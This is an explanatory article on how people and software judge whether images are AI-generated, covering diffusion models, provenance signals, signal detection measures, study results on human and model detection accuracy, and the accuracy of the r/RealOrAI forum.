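# Recognising and naming AI-generated images: who can tell, what counts as AI art, and what "AI slop" means

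## What is being judged when someone calls a picture AI

An AI-generated image is a picture made by a generative model, usually in response to a written prompt. A generative model is a computer program trained on a large collection of examples to produce new items of the same kind. Researchers began developing models that turn text into pictures in the mid-2010s, and in 2022 DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion produced results that began to approach photographs and human drawing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone.

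People who see a picture online may guess whether a machine made it, argue over whether it counts as AI art, or dismiss it as "AI slop". "AI art" is a contested name for pictures made with generative models and presented as art. "AI slop" is a pejorative for AI-generated content that seems careless, mass-produced or unwanted. Some people also accuse the person who posted the picture, or ask a moderator for a ban or a label.

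A commenter who writes "this is AI" under a drawing may mean that a program produced it, that the poster put in little effort, or that the drawing is bad. The commenter can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

### Origin, degree and worth

Origin is whether a model produced what the viewer sees, a question of fact that evidence can settle, at least in principle. Degree is how much of the work a person did, and it runs along a scale with no obvious cut-off. Worth covers whether the picture is any good and whether the people who came across it wanted it there, and it depends partly on taste and partly on the setting.

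One picture shows how far the answers can come apart. The artist August Kamp used DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, to extend Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* beyond its frame, so that the girl, whom Vermeer set against plain darkness, now has a room around her. OpenAI used the result to advertise the feature, and IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting* reproduced it to illustrate a new category of media. (IPTC, the International Press Telecommunications Council, sets technical standards for the news industry.)

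On origin, a model made the room and Vermeer made the girl, so neither "AI" nor "not AI" describes the whole picture. On degree, OpenAI's caption credits Kamp and DALL·E jointly, but nobody can tell from the finished picture how many attempts Kamp discarded or how closely the prompts specified the furniture. On worth, the picture worked well as a demonstration, but the same file would be a nuisance to a student looking for a faithful reproduction of the painting, even though its origin and the labour behind it would be the same.

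The vocabulary that IPTC (2024) publishes for tagging media separates some of these matters. It has different entries for a photograph straight from a digital camera, for "Human-edited media", for "Edited using Generative AI" and for "Created using Generative AI", but none for quality or motive. When IPTC drafted the expanded list, it deliberately left out the word "deepfake" because the terms were meant to describe how a file was made, not the intent behind it.

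### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a very large number of captioned pictures and gradually add random noise to each until only static remains. They then train a neural network to reverse the process by estimating which part of a noisy picture is noise, given the picture and its caption. Over many examples, the network learns to associate words with shapes, colours and arrangements.

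To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise and a prompt. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts some of it, and the cycle repeats. The broad layout usually settles in the early passes and fine detail comes late. Different starting noise gives a different picture from the same prompt, so users can rerun a prompt until they like the result. To save computing, most systems do all this on a compressed version of the image, a much smaller grid of numbers, which a separate component expands into pixels at the end.

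The amount of work a person puts into an AI-generated picture can vary widely. Someone may type five words and post the first result, or spend an evening rewriting the prompt and discarding candidates. The amount of detail in the picture is a poor guide to that effort. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which the software searches the web and reasons about a short prompt before it produces the picture, so a crowded, well-researched infographic may have come from a one-sentence prompt.

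### Editing tools and mixed pictures

The same technology can change part of a picture. In inpainting, or "fill", a user marks out a region and the model regenerates it from the text prompt and the surrounding pixels (*SalArt-VQA*, 2026). Outpainting, or "extend", fills the blank area beyond the frame in the same way, and was used to add a room around Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. Other editors don't need a marked region, so a user can upload a photograph and ask in words for a new background or a different style.

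Edits of that last kind used to be easy to notice because the person's face came back similar but not the same. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found in early testing that ChatGPT Images 2.5, released that September, was much better at preserving the likeness of people and pets. A viewer who knows the subject is therefore less likely to notice that a model edited the picture.

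Many pictures mix human and AI work. A photographer removes a lamp post with generative fill, an illustrator draws the figures by hand and has a model paint the street behind them, or somebody generates a whole scene and then repaints half of it. A picture that a person made with a model's help on part of the work is usually called an AI-assisted image, though people disagree about how much AI involvement makes a picture "AI art". IPTC's list even has an entry for pictures that a phone merges automatically from several exposures, sometimes with non-generative AI, so a loose enough definition of "AI" would include most holiday photos.

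### Why extra fingers and garbled lettering became rarer

The denoising network reproduces visual features that tend to appear next to each other, and no step in the procedure checks the number of fingers or the spelling of words. Early models reproduced these patterns well for fur and clouds, where small deviations don't matter, and badly for hands and text, where one extra stroke is a mistake.

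Researchers never fully settled why hands went wrong. *HandRefiner* (2023) pointed to geometry, since a hand is three-dimensional and its fingers hide one another in a flat picture. Another suggestion was that hands in training photographs are often small and partly covered, by a cup for instance. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) cast doubt on that idea. It described a model trained only on clear, high-resolution photographs of the hands of 190 people, opening and closing their fingers against a plain white background. The model still produced hands with too many or too few fingers. The paper attributed this to what it calls mode interpolation. The training pictures fall into distinct clusters, and the model, which learns a smooth approximation of them, sometimes produces a picture that falls between two clusters, where no real hand exists.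 If so, better photographs alone would not have solved the problem.

*HandRefiner* repaired malformed hands in finished pictures. It fitted a three-dimensional model of a hand to the malformed one and used the resulting depth map to guide the repainting of that region, without retraining the generator. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) credits the improved lettering in OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to the model handling text as language before drawing it as shapes. It gives a reported text accuracy of 99%, compared with roughly 94% for Google's earlier Nano Banana Pro. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the general improvement in generated images comes from methods like these and how much from larger models and better data, because the companies publish little about their training.

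The Duke article's author doubted the 99% because the software had added a building that does not exist to a test picture of a real place. Unlike a sixth finger, this is a mistake that only someone who knows the place can catch.

Image generators still make the old errors. Among the Midjourney pictures in *SalArt-VQA* (June 2026), the flaws included in the test set were most often in hands and limbs. But a reviewer for Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, who compared three current tools and expected mangled hands and gibberish posters, found the results "mostly competent". Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, a study of faked legal evidence, describe cues such as distorted text as "increasingly unstable". A hand without errors used to be weak evidence that a person made the picture, and is now close to no evidence.

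### Provenance signals

Provenance is the record of where an image came from and how someone made it. A provenance signal is a machine-readable mark of that origin, and three kinds are in use.

Metadata is descriptive text stored in the image file alongside the picture. IPTC recommends that image generators write the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" there, which any program that reads the field can display.

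A C2PA record, also called a Content Credential, is cryptographically signed metadata. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which wrote the standard. The record can list when someone created a file and with what tool, what edits followed, and whether AI made them. Any later change to the picture or the record breaks the match between the two, which reveals tampering.

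An invisible watermark sits in the pixels. In Google DeepMind's SynthID, an encoder adds a faint pattern to the finished image and a matching decoder looks for it (*SynthID-Image*, 2025).

Companies combine these signals because each has gaps. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* acknowledges that even a screenshot can remove metadata, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes SynthID as a second layer under the C2PA record.

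A signal is good evidence of a picture's origin, but its absence proves little, since marking is voluntary and many tools never do it. The signals differ in how much they show about the extent of AI use. A C2PA record can list individual edits, whereas the public check that Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* offers shows whether a participating company's AI generated or edited the file, so it doesn't distinguish a photograph retouched with AI from a wholly generated image. None of the signals measures a picture's worth. C2PA says that provenance information alone cannot establish whether a picture is true or accurate, only where it came from and whether anyone has altered it since.

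### Measuring how well people judge origin

When no signal of an image's origin survives, people have to judge by eye, and researchers need a way to score their judgments. The percentage of right answers is a poor score, though it is the obvious choice.

Suppose a moderator has 100 pictures from a forum and knows that 20 are AI-generated and 80 are human-made. The base rate, meaning the true share of AI-generated images in a set, is 20% here. Three people sort the pictures. Mira is cautious and says "AI" only when fairly sure. Tom is suspicious by nature. Lou answers "human-made" for all 100 without opening the files.

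| | Mira | Tom | Lou |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images called AI (of 20) | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Human-made images called AI (of 80) | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 90% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 78% | 80% |

The hit rate is the share of AI-generated images that a judge correctly calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human-made images that the judge wrongly calls AI. Accuracy combines the two, and the base rate determines how much each counts. This is why Lou, without looking at the pictures, scored higher than Tom, who caught 18 of the 20 AI-generated ones. If the set had held 80 AI-generated pictures and 20 human-made ones, Tom would have scored 87% and Mira 78% with the same hit and false-alarm rates.

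Mira and Tom differ in response bias, a tendency to favour one answer whatever the image shows. Psychologists' standard tool for separating this bias from skill is signal detection theory, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to use it. For pictures, the theory assumes that every image gives the viewer a stronger or weaker impression of being AI-generated. The impressions from human-made pictures form one bell curve, and those from AI-generated pictures form another, shifted towards stronger impressions and partly overlapping the first. The viewer sets a threshold and says "AI" to every image above it. Lowering the threshold catches more AI-generated images but also mislabels more human-made ones. A viewer can do better on both counts only if the gap between the curves is wider.

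The width of that gap is the sensitivity measure, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The conversion matters because some percentage points are harder to gain than others. Going from 50% to 60% moves z by about 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% moves it by 1.1.

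For Mira, z(75%) is 0.674 and z(10%) is −1.282, so d′ is 0.674 + 1.282, or 1.96. For Tom, the 0.674 and 1.282 swap places in the sum, so d′ is again 1.96 and the two are equally good at telling the pictures apart. Someone who flips a coin has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 50% each, which gives a d′ of 0. If a judge has no leaning either way and half the pictures are AI-generated, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% right answers, 2 to about 84% and 3 to about 93%.

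The criterion c measures this leaning. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI images in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, where a negative c means a tendency to say "AI" and a positive c a tendency to say "real". Mira's c is +0.30 and Tom's is −0.30. A leaning is not necessarily a fault. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of juries, which need less evidence to convict when the sentence is lenient. Similarly, a moderator who only adds a label can reasonably call a picture AI on less evidence than one who bans accounts.

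d′ measures skill alone only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect. There is a specific reason to doubt it for AI images, which come from both crude and excellent generators, probably making their curve wider. Lou's d′ also can't be calculated without slightly adjusting the counts, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make such an adjustment in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. They also report balanced accuracy, which gives real and AI-generated images equal total weight whatever the mix. Mira and Tom would tie on this measure at 82.5%.

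Someone with a good d′ can still be wrong when they call a particular picture AI. Of the 38 pictures Tom called AI, 20 were human-made. If only 4 of the 100 pictures had been AI-generated, Tom would have correctly called about 4 AI and wrongly called 24 AI at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

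## Judging by eye whether an image is AI-generated

Researchers usually test whether people can recognise AI-generated images by mixing them with real photographs and asking people to sort them one at a time. Normally about half of the images are AI-generated, so random guessing would get about 50% right. Participants averaged 54% in Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and 85% in Kim and Kim (2026), *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. Both studies used pictures of people and recruited volunteers online.

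### Scores from 54% to 85%

Pavão's test had 120 pictures. The real ones came from CC12M, a large public collection of captioned web images. Pavão gave the captions to Midjourney v7, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. The 165 participants played 233 rounds of 20 pictures. They correctly identified 52% of the AI-generated images and 56% of the real ones, a d′ of about 0.2, which is barely better than chance. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%.

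Kim and Kim started from 70 photographs in Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public set of face portraits. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 to write prompts that would recreate the photographs, then had each system generate portraits from its own prompts. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 judged 20 portraits each, half of them real, after four practice portraits with feedback. The mean score was 85.2% and the median 90%.

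Scores fell with age. Kim and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that people in their twenties scored 88.5%, those in their forties 80.5% and those in their sixties 65.9%. The decline was about 0.6 points per year of age on phones and about 0.2 on computers. On phones, women in their sixties scored 16 points below men of the same age. Kim and Kim found no such gap on computers, but few older people took the test on one. Nearly four in five participants were under 40, so a sample with the age mix of the general adult population would probably have scored below 85%.

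Three other tests had results in between. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements that more than 12,500 people made in the online quiz "Real or Not" in the first week of August 2024. Players were right 62% of the time. About two thirds of the images they saw were AI-generated, so a player who always answered "AI" would have scored about 68%.

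In the main phase of a 2024 experiment reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), 37,568 people judged images with about 75% accuracy, excluding images that more than 90% of viewers judged correctly. Tan and colleagues found 65% accuracy among 136 people without forensic training, who judged the kind of photograph that turns up in small legal disputes, such as a damaged parcel or spoiled food.

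| Test | Generators | Choice of AI-generated images | AI-generated images caught | Real images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Midjourney v7 | Most realistic of several attempts | 52% | 56% |
| Roca and colleagues | DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion and others | Mix of easy and hard | 63% | about 60% |
| Tan and colleagues | Six generators from late 2025 | First valid output | 65% | 64% |
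| Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues | Midjourney, Firefly, Stable Diffusion | 450 picked from over 3,000 | 76% | 74% |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | One recreation of each photograph per generator | 85% | 86% |

### Why 54% and 85% can both be right

Hand-picking accounts for some of the gap. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues measured its effect by generating 482 new images from the prompts for 39 of their picked images, without choosing among the results. The picked images were harder to recognise than 84% of the new ones. Picking lowered detection by about 8 points for Midjourney and 19 for Adobe's Firefly. Pavão used Midjourney, so picking alone probably doesn't explain the 31-point difference.

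The choice of generator can matter much more. Tan and colleagues sent the same 200 prompts to six generators and did not select among the results. Participants recognised 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 52.5% from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, 51% from Flux 2 Max and 48.5% from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. The prompts asked for the flaws of ordinary snapshots, such as poor lighting and background clutter, which may have helped the stronger generators as much as their technical quality did. People can be left guessing even when nobody has selected the most convincing images.

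The choice of real photographs also matters, because viewers compare them with the generated images. Kim and Kim's all came from one collection of faces, whereas Pavão's came from across the web. If the real faces shared a casual look and the generated ones were smoother, viewers could sort them by style, especially after seeing practice examples with the answers. Neither paper tests this, so it is a guess. The portraits weren't trivially easy, though, since some of the 19 AI models that Kim and colleagues later tested on them scored below 65%.

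People judge a given image more accurately when they see it for longer. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues randomly varied viewing time, and detection of AI-generated images rose from 72% after one second to 82% after twenty. Accuracy on real photographs levelled off at about 77% after five seconds. Longer viewing did not go with higher accuracy across two other studies that used different pictures. Phone users in Kim and Kim's test took about 3 seconds over each AI-generated portrait, while Pavão's participants averaged 7.3 seconds per picture and did far worse.

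Without that random assignment, answer times are hard to interpret. Pavão found that slower answers were more often right, but in Tan and colleagues' data, accuracy fell from 72% among the fastest fifth of answers to 61% among the slowest fifth, probably because people spend longer on pictures they find hard to judge.

No one has tested the same people on both sets of pictures, so nobody knows how many of the 31 points are due to each cause. Neither score directly estimates how well someone scrolling through a feed would do, because the participants knew that some pictures were fake and were looking for them. Pavão argues that people who post AI-generated photographs also choose their best attempt, which is a fair reason to expect something nearer 54% when the poster wants to deceive. Many posters don't want to deceive, and their images may be much easier to spot. The generators have also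 improved, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI-generated content as harder to distinguish from real content than it was in January 2025.

### Pictures that mislead most viewers

In the "Real or Not" quiz, players did best on pictures of people (65%) and worst on landscapes and city views (about 59%; Mynavi News, 2025). Roca and colleagues suggest that people are so practised at reading faces that they notice when one is off. However, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues found that people spotted fewer generated portraits (73%) than generated full-body pictures (77%). A portrait has a simple pose and often a blurred background, so the generator has fewer places to make a mistake.

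Players scored below 50% on photographs in which Roca and colleagues had used inpainting to replace a single object. Most of each picture was still a real photograph, so a general impression that it looked real was mostly correct. Players also scored below 50% on faces from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator. Those faces looked like amateur snapshots, as did the photographs used to train the networks.

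Only three of the quiz's 1,000 or so images fooled more than 80% of players, and all three were real photographs from the US National Archives. The hardest, which 12.6% of players got right, shows American troops in Afghanistan. It looked fake to most players, with its strange light and a helicopter whose rotor blades seem frozen because the camera's shutter was so fast.

### Which visual cues help

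Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues invited people to explain why they thought an image was AI-generated and received 34,675 comments. About 61% mentioned anatomy, such as odd hands or faces, and 21% mentioned objects that could not work. The researchers then examined 218 of the harder images themselves and found faulty objects in 59% and faulty anatomy in 51%. Viewers paid most attention to bodies and overlooked faulty objects, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a denim jacket.

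Faulty objects also take longer to notice. When viewers had unlimited time instead of one second, their accuracy rose by 18 points on images with faulty objects, compared with 11 points on images with anatomical errors or an artificial style.

Kim and colleagues checked whether the cues people said they used were linked to better scores, allowing for age, sex and device. Of the nine visual cues on the list, only skin and surface texture was linked to better scores, by 3.8 points. The most popular cue, a "painting-like" appearance, which 69% of participants ticked, had no reliable link with accuracy. People who said they relied on the eyes or on abnormal text did slightly worse. These are correlations with what people reported after the test, and people who ticked "texture" may be more careful viewers.

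Many people also recognise the typical style of some image generators. Roca and colleagues think the public has learned the over-refined, studio-like look of Midjourney and DALL-E, since players recognised images from those generators more easily. Style is a less reliable cue when someone wants to hide that an image is AI-generated, because they can avoid that look by asking the generator for an amateur snapshot.

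The evidence about these cues comes from generators of 2024 and mid-2025. In Tan and colleagues' test, participants did no better than chance on images from the strongest generators, which date from late 2025. They also wrongly called 51% of real photographs of receipts AI-generated, the highest false-alarm rate of the ten categories, perhaps because faded print and cryptic abbreviations resemble the garbled lettering of older generators.

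### How confidence relates to accuracy

Tan and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, with 7 the most confident. People were right about 30% of the time when they chose 2 and 82% of the time when they chose 7, so confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to accuracy.

Participants were also overconfident overall. The researchers treated 1 on the confidence scale as a pure guess and 7 as complete certainty, so the average rating of 5.2 meant people were about 85% sure, but they were right only 65% of the time. They could also answer "unsure", but did so for only 5% of pictures, even though a third of their definite answers were wrong.

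Kim and Kim instead asked people how good they thought they were at detecting AI images in general. People who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But they rated themselves right after judging the 20 portraits, so the ratings may partly reflect how easy the test had felt. The correlations therefore don't show that commenters who say they can spot AI images actually can.

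### Artists, frequent users and training

*Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024), the largest test of artists, is now mostly of historical interest. It used 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, from anime to watercolour, and 350 matching images from five then-current generators, including Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3. Members of the public averaged 59% accuracy. The 3,803 professional artists who volunteered averaged 75%, and 13 artists the researchers knew had experience identifying AI images averaged 83%. The professionals did best on cartoons (82%) and worst on oil and acrylic paintings (66%).

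The 13 experts used knowledge that most viewers lack. In one watercolour they noticed white quills over a dark area, which transparent paint can't produce. But they also wrongly called 21% of the human works AI-generated, often because they mistook an artist's error for a machine's. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, for example, they treated the slightly misplaced shadow of a window latch as a sign of AI. The generators in the test are long out of date, but human artists still make such mistakes, so experts probably still make false accusations.

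There is only weak evidence that people who often use image generators are better at recognising AI-generated images. In Kim and Kim's test, accuracy rose only weakly with exposure to AI (a correlation of 0.25 on phones). Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US intelligence analysts in 2024. Those who rarely used generative AI wrongly called 40.5% of real photographs AI-generated, compared with 18.5% for daily users. But overall accuracy differed by only about 4 percentage points, so the daily users probably missed more of the AI-generated images. The difference between the groups seems to reflect less suspicion among daily users more than greater skill. Each group had only about ten people.

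That experiment was mainly a test of a 30-minute lesson in which an expert went through 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 after it. Their accuracy was 72% before the lesson, and the researchers report a gain of 9 points, mostly on real photographs.

Their published estimates point to a smaller gain, mostly on AI-generated images. Half the analysts saw one set of images (A) before the lesson and another (B) after it, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. One group's score rose by 10 points and the other's by 1. The reported 9 is the difference between those two gains, so it depends on how much easier set A was than set B. Comparing scores on the same set before and after the lesson gives a gain of 6 points on set A and 5 on set B. The same method gives gains of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones.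 The researchers' signal detection analysis is consistent with this. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, and they leaned slightly more towards answering "AI" after the lesson, although that shift was small enough to be chance.

Shorter lessons can help as well. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five of them on 1,200 Americans, including written tips, tips with example pictures and a spot-the-error game. The lessons improved recognition of AI-generated images by up to 13 points without making people more suspicious of real ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues note that in some earlier experiments, training raised detection of AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5 points.

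Both lessons taught people to look for faults that were common in 2024. Geissler and colleagues listed merged fingers, glossy skin and unreadable text among their tips, and most of their example pictures came from DALL-E 3. These errors have become rarer, so the same list would be less useful to someone learning it today. Neither experiment shows whether the skill carries over to newer generators.

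### People compared with software

Detectors, which are programs trained to classify images as real or AI-generated, have often been much more accurate than people. In Ha and colleagues' test, the commercial detector Hive classified 98% of images correctly and never labelled human art as AI-generated. Roca and colleagues report more than 95% accuracy for their own detector. But two other commercial detectors in Ha and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 24% and 67% of the human art.

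Re-digitising a picture, for example by photographing it on a screen, can also affect the result. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), a detector called GramNet recognised 75% of real images in their original form and 62% after they were re-digitised.

General-purpose AI models have only recently caught up with people. Kim and colleagues gave the portraits from Kim and Kim's experiment to 19 vision-language models, AI systems that take in both pictures and text. Each model saw four labelled examples and then judged 198 portraits. In June 2026 the best of 14 models scored 87.1%, about the same as adults in their twenties and thirties. Among another five models released by July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% on its first run and averaged 91.9% when the researchers repeated the test with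 different labelled examples.

The paper's title adds that the models have not overtaken people in "calibration", which here means the balance between suspicion and trust. People of every age were almost evenly balanced, with a criterion c near zero. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI-generated portraits but also called 23% of the real photographs AI, for a c of −0.97. GPT-5.6 Sol was biased towards calling images real, with a c of +0.44. Calibration more often means how well stated confidence matches accuracy, and the newer models did well by that measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within a tenth of a point of its score, while one of the June models had been overconfident by 29 points.

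The models' verdicts were also unstable. Across six runs with different labelled examples, about a quarter of them changed at least once, though some of this was ordinary variation between runs. The models' explanations were a poor guide too. A model that cited over-smooth skin usually called the portrait AI-generated whether or not it was, so the phrase mostly restated the verdict. About half of the human participants said they had relied on a feeling, which the models almost never said.

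Part of the models' lead may come from some of them having been trained on the portraits. Kim and colleagues can't rule this out, because the portraits have been publicly available since August 2025 in files that reveal which are real. The result also covers only portraits from two generators of July 2025. On Tan and colleagues' dispute photographs, four models from late 2025 never labelled a real image as fake, but they detected only 44% of the AI-generated ones and 6% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image. Neither study tested the July 2026 models on such photographs. Tan and colleagues found that people and models mostly made different mistakes, so a person's opinion combined with a model's can be more informative than the opinions of two people or two models.

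### A procedure for a single viewer

1. Before looking closely, estimate how common AI-generated images are where the picture appeared. A forum for Midjourney users and a local newspaper call for different starting points.
2. Look for at least ten seconds, enlarging the picture if possible. Start with the objects and the background, because most people check faces and hands anyway. Does each strap, handle and reflection make sense?
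3. For each oddity, think of an ordinary cause. A fast shutter, heavy compression, retouching or a tired illustrator can all produce something strange.
4. Settle on "probably AI", "probably not" or "can't tell", and use the last one freely.
5. If anything depends on the answer, treat it as a reason to investigate. Look for a provenance signal, trace the source, or ask other people, as users of Reddit's r/RealOrAI forum do (the subject of *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026)).

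A clearly impossible detail in a photograph, such as a strap that merges into a jacket, is good evidence that an AI model produced at least that part of the image. It doesn't show whether the whole image is AI-generated, and in a drawing it may be the artist's mistake.

An overall impression is much weaker evidence. If 20% of the pictures on a forum are AI-generated, and a viewer is as accurate as the people in Tan and colleagues' test, a picture the viewer calls AI has about a 31% chance of being AI-generated. The chance is about 60% with the accuracy of Kim and Kim's participants, and about 23% with that of Pavão's, barely above the forum's 20%. At Tan and colleagues' rates, about 12% of the pictures the viewer judges human-made would also be AI-generated.

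## Checking with other people and tracing the source

A viewer who can't tell by eye whether a picture is AI-generated can ask other people or trace its source. Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI do both in public. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, measured how often they are right.

### How r/RealOrAI works

Members post a picture, video or audio clip, and other members argue over whether AI made it. Posters tag each post "help" if they don't know and want an opinion, or "guess" if they know and are testing everyone else. The rules require anyone who calls a post AI to give a reason.

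On "guess" posts, nobody may reveal the answer in the comments. Twelve hours after the post goes up, a program called RealOrAI-Bot publishes a score that sums up the comments, from 0 (everyone thinks it is real) to 1 (everyone thinks it is AI). The bot also asks the poster for the answer by private message and publishes the reply. People who comment in the first 12 hours can read one another's comments but see neither the score nor the answer.

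Elmas collected 7,945 posts and 288,277 comments from August 2022 to April 2026, but analysed only the posts made after the bot started work in May 2025, about 92% of the total. These include 898 "guess" posts. Most of their posters never sent the bot an answer, and some posts drew too few comments for a score, which left 285 posts with both an answer and a score. Of these, 119 were AI-generated and 166 were real. The answers are self-reported, and posters who replied may have posted different material from those who didn't.

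### How often the forum is right

Elmas counted a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "AI".

| | Members' verdict: AI | Members' verdict: real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated posts | 95 | 24 | 119 |
| Real posts | 55 | 111 | 166 |

Members got 206 of the 285 posts right, or 72.3%. Someone who answered "real" every time would have scored 58%. Members identified 95 of the 119 AI posts, a hit rate of 80%, and wrongly called 55 of the 166 real posts AI, a false-alarm rate of 33%. This gives a d′ of about 1.27 and a criterion c of about −0.20, so members leaned towards answering "AI". More than a third of the 150 posts they called AI were real, which is a serious error rate if the post is one artist's work.

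Individuals in Tan and colleagues' test had a d′ of about 0.74. The forum did better, but the comparison is loose because the pictures were different, the forum's set included 44 videos, and people who post a "guess" usually want it to be hard. On the 179 posts tagged as photos, members were right 72% of the time, the same as overall. They mistook 5 of 23 human-made pieces of digital art for AI, a lower rate than for photos, but the sample is too small to show that digital art is easier to judge.

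### Growing suspicion

Over the year, members became more likely to say "AI" for both real and AI-generated posts. For real posts, the odds of a wrong verdict (the chance of a wrong verdict divided by that of a right one) rose by about 16% a month, a trend that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). At that pace, a false-alarm rate of 25% would grow to about 45% in six months. For AI-generated posts, the odds of a right verdict rose by about 14% a month, though the evidence for that trend was weaker (p = 0.056).

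The two changes nearly cancelled out. In the paper's introduction, Elmas writes that accuracy declined over the period, but the test in the results section, which is the better guide, found no significant fall (p = 0.22). If accuracy had been steady, a change at least this large would still turn up about 22% of the time.

This happens when viewers need less evidence to say "AI" and their skill stays about the same. Elmas lists better generators, changing habits in the community and a different mix of posts as possible causes. Better generators alone don't explain it well, because they should have made AI-generated posts harder to catch, and members were catching at least as many as before. Some extra suspicion may be reasonable if AI-generated pictures have become more common, but members who expect AI will mistake more real photographs for it.

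### The reasons commenters give

Elmas chose several AI language models by how well they matched people's labels on 150 comments. The models then sorted 10,745 comments that gave both a verdict and a reason. A comment could give more than one kind of reason. The last column covers 821 short summaries of whole threads, which the bot began to publish in February 2026.

| Reason | Share of comments | Share of these that concluded "AI" | Share of thread summaries |
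|---|---|---|---|
| A detail the commenter could see or hear | 70.5% | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Whether the scene is plausible | 20.7% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Consistency between frames or images | 10.4% | 48.3% | 13.4% |
| Knowledge of AI tools and their faults | 8.1% | 37.8% | 11.4% |
| Personal expertise in the subject | 4.4% | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| Tracing the source | 3.9% | 31.7% | 20.6% |

Overall, 53% of the comments concluded that the image was AI-generated. Comments that traced the source or drew on knowledge of the subject mostly concluded that it was not. For example, someone finds the same photograph in an old post, or a nurse explains why the monitor looks the way it does. Elmas treats such reasons as more reliable, which is plausible, but the paper compares each kind of reason with the commenters' verdicts, not with the correct answers.

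People who mentioned lettering or fine detail split almost evenly between "AI" and "real", since they took garbled text as evidence of AI and legible text as evidence of a real photograph. Comments about hands, faces and limbs concluded "AI" 66% of the time. Comments about film grain and ordinary wear did so only 11% of the time, although people can prompt an image generator to add grain.

Source-tracing appears in about a fifth of the thread summaries but in only one comment in 25. Part of that gap exists because a summary covers many comments. If each of six comments in a thread had a 3.9% chance of citing a source, 21% of threads would contain at least one that did. By the same reasoning, nearly every summary would mention a visual detail, but in fact summaries mention them slightly less often than comments do. The summaries leave out many arguments about visual details and tend to keep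 the sources.

Elmas's explanation is that one person's reverse-image match can settle a whole thread, though a confident but mistaken match could settle it too. The ban on giving away answers probably discourages people from searching on "guess" posts, whereas 774 of the 821 summaries come from "help" posts. The 3.9% therefore probably understates how often people would trace a source if they only wanted to know the answer.

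### Why two or three commenters can mislead

The usual argument for asking a crowd goes back to 1907, when the statistician Francis Galton reported on a country fair contest to guess the weight of an ox. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) uses the contest, which drew roughly 800 varied guesses, to illustrate how a combined judgement can be closer to the truth than one person's. Combining guesses works well when some are too high and others too low, so that the errors cancel, but badly when most people err in the same direction, as members of r/RealOrAI tend to.

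Elmas scored the reasoned comments on "guess" posts one by one and found that 66% were right. The published rates imply that about 45% of the comments on real posts called those posts AI. Elmas then took a majority vote among the reasoned comments on each post.

| Reasoned comments on the post | Posts | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92 | 65% |
| Two, in agreement | 26 | 65% |
| Three | 20 | 45% |
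| Four or more | 27 | 85% |

On 19 other posts, two commenters disagreed, so there was no majority. On the posts with three comments, the majority was wrong 11 times, and in 9 of those cases it called a real post AI.
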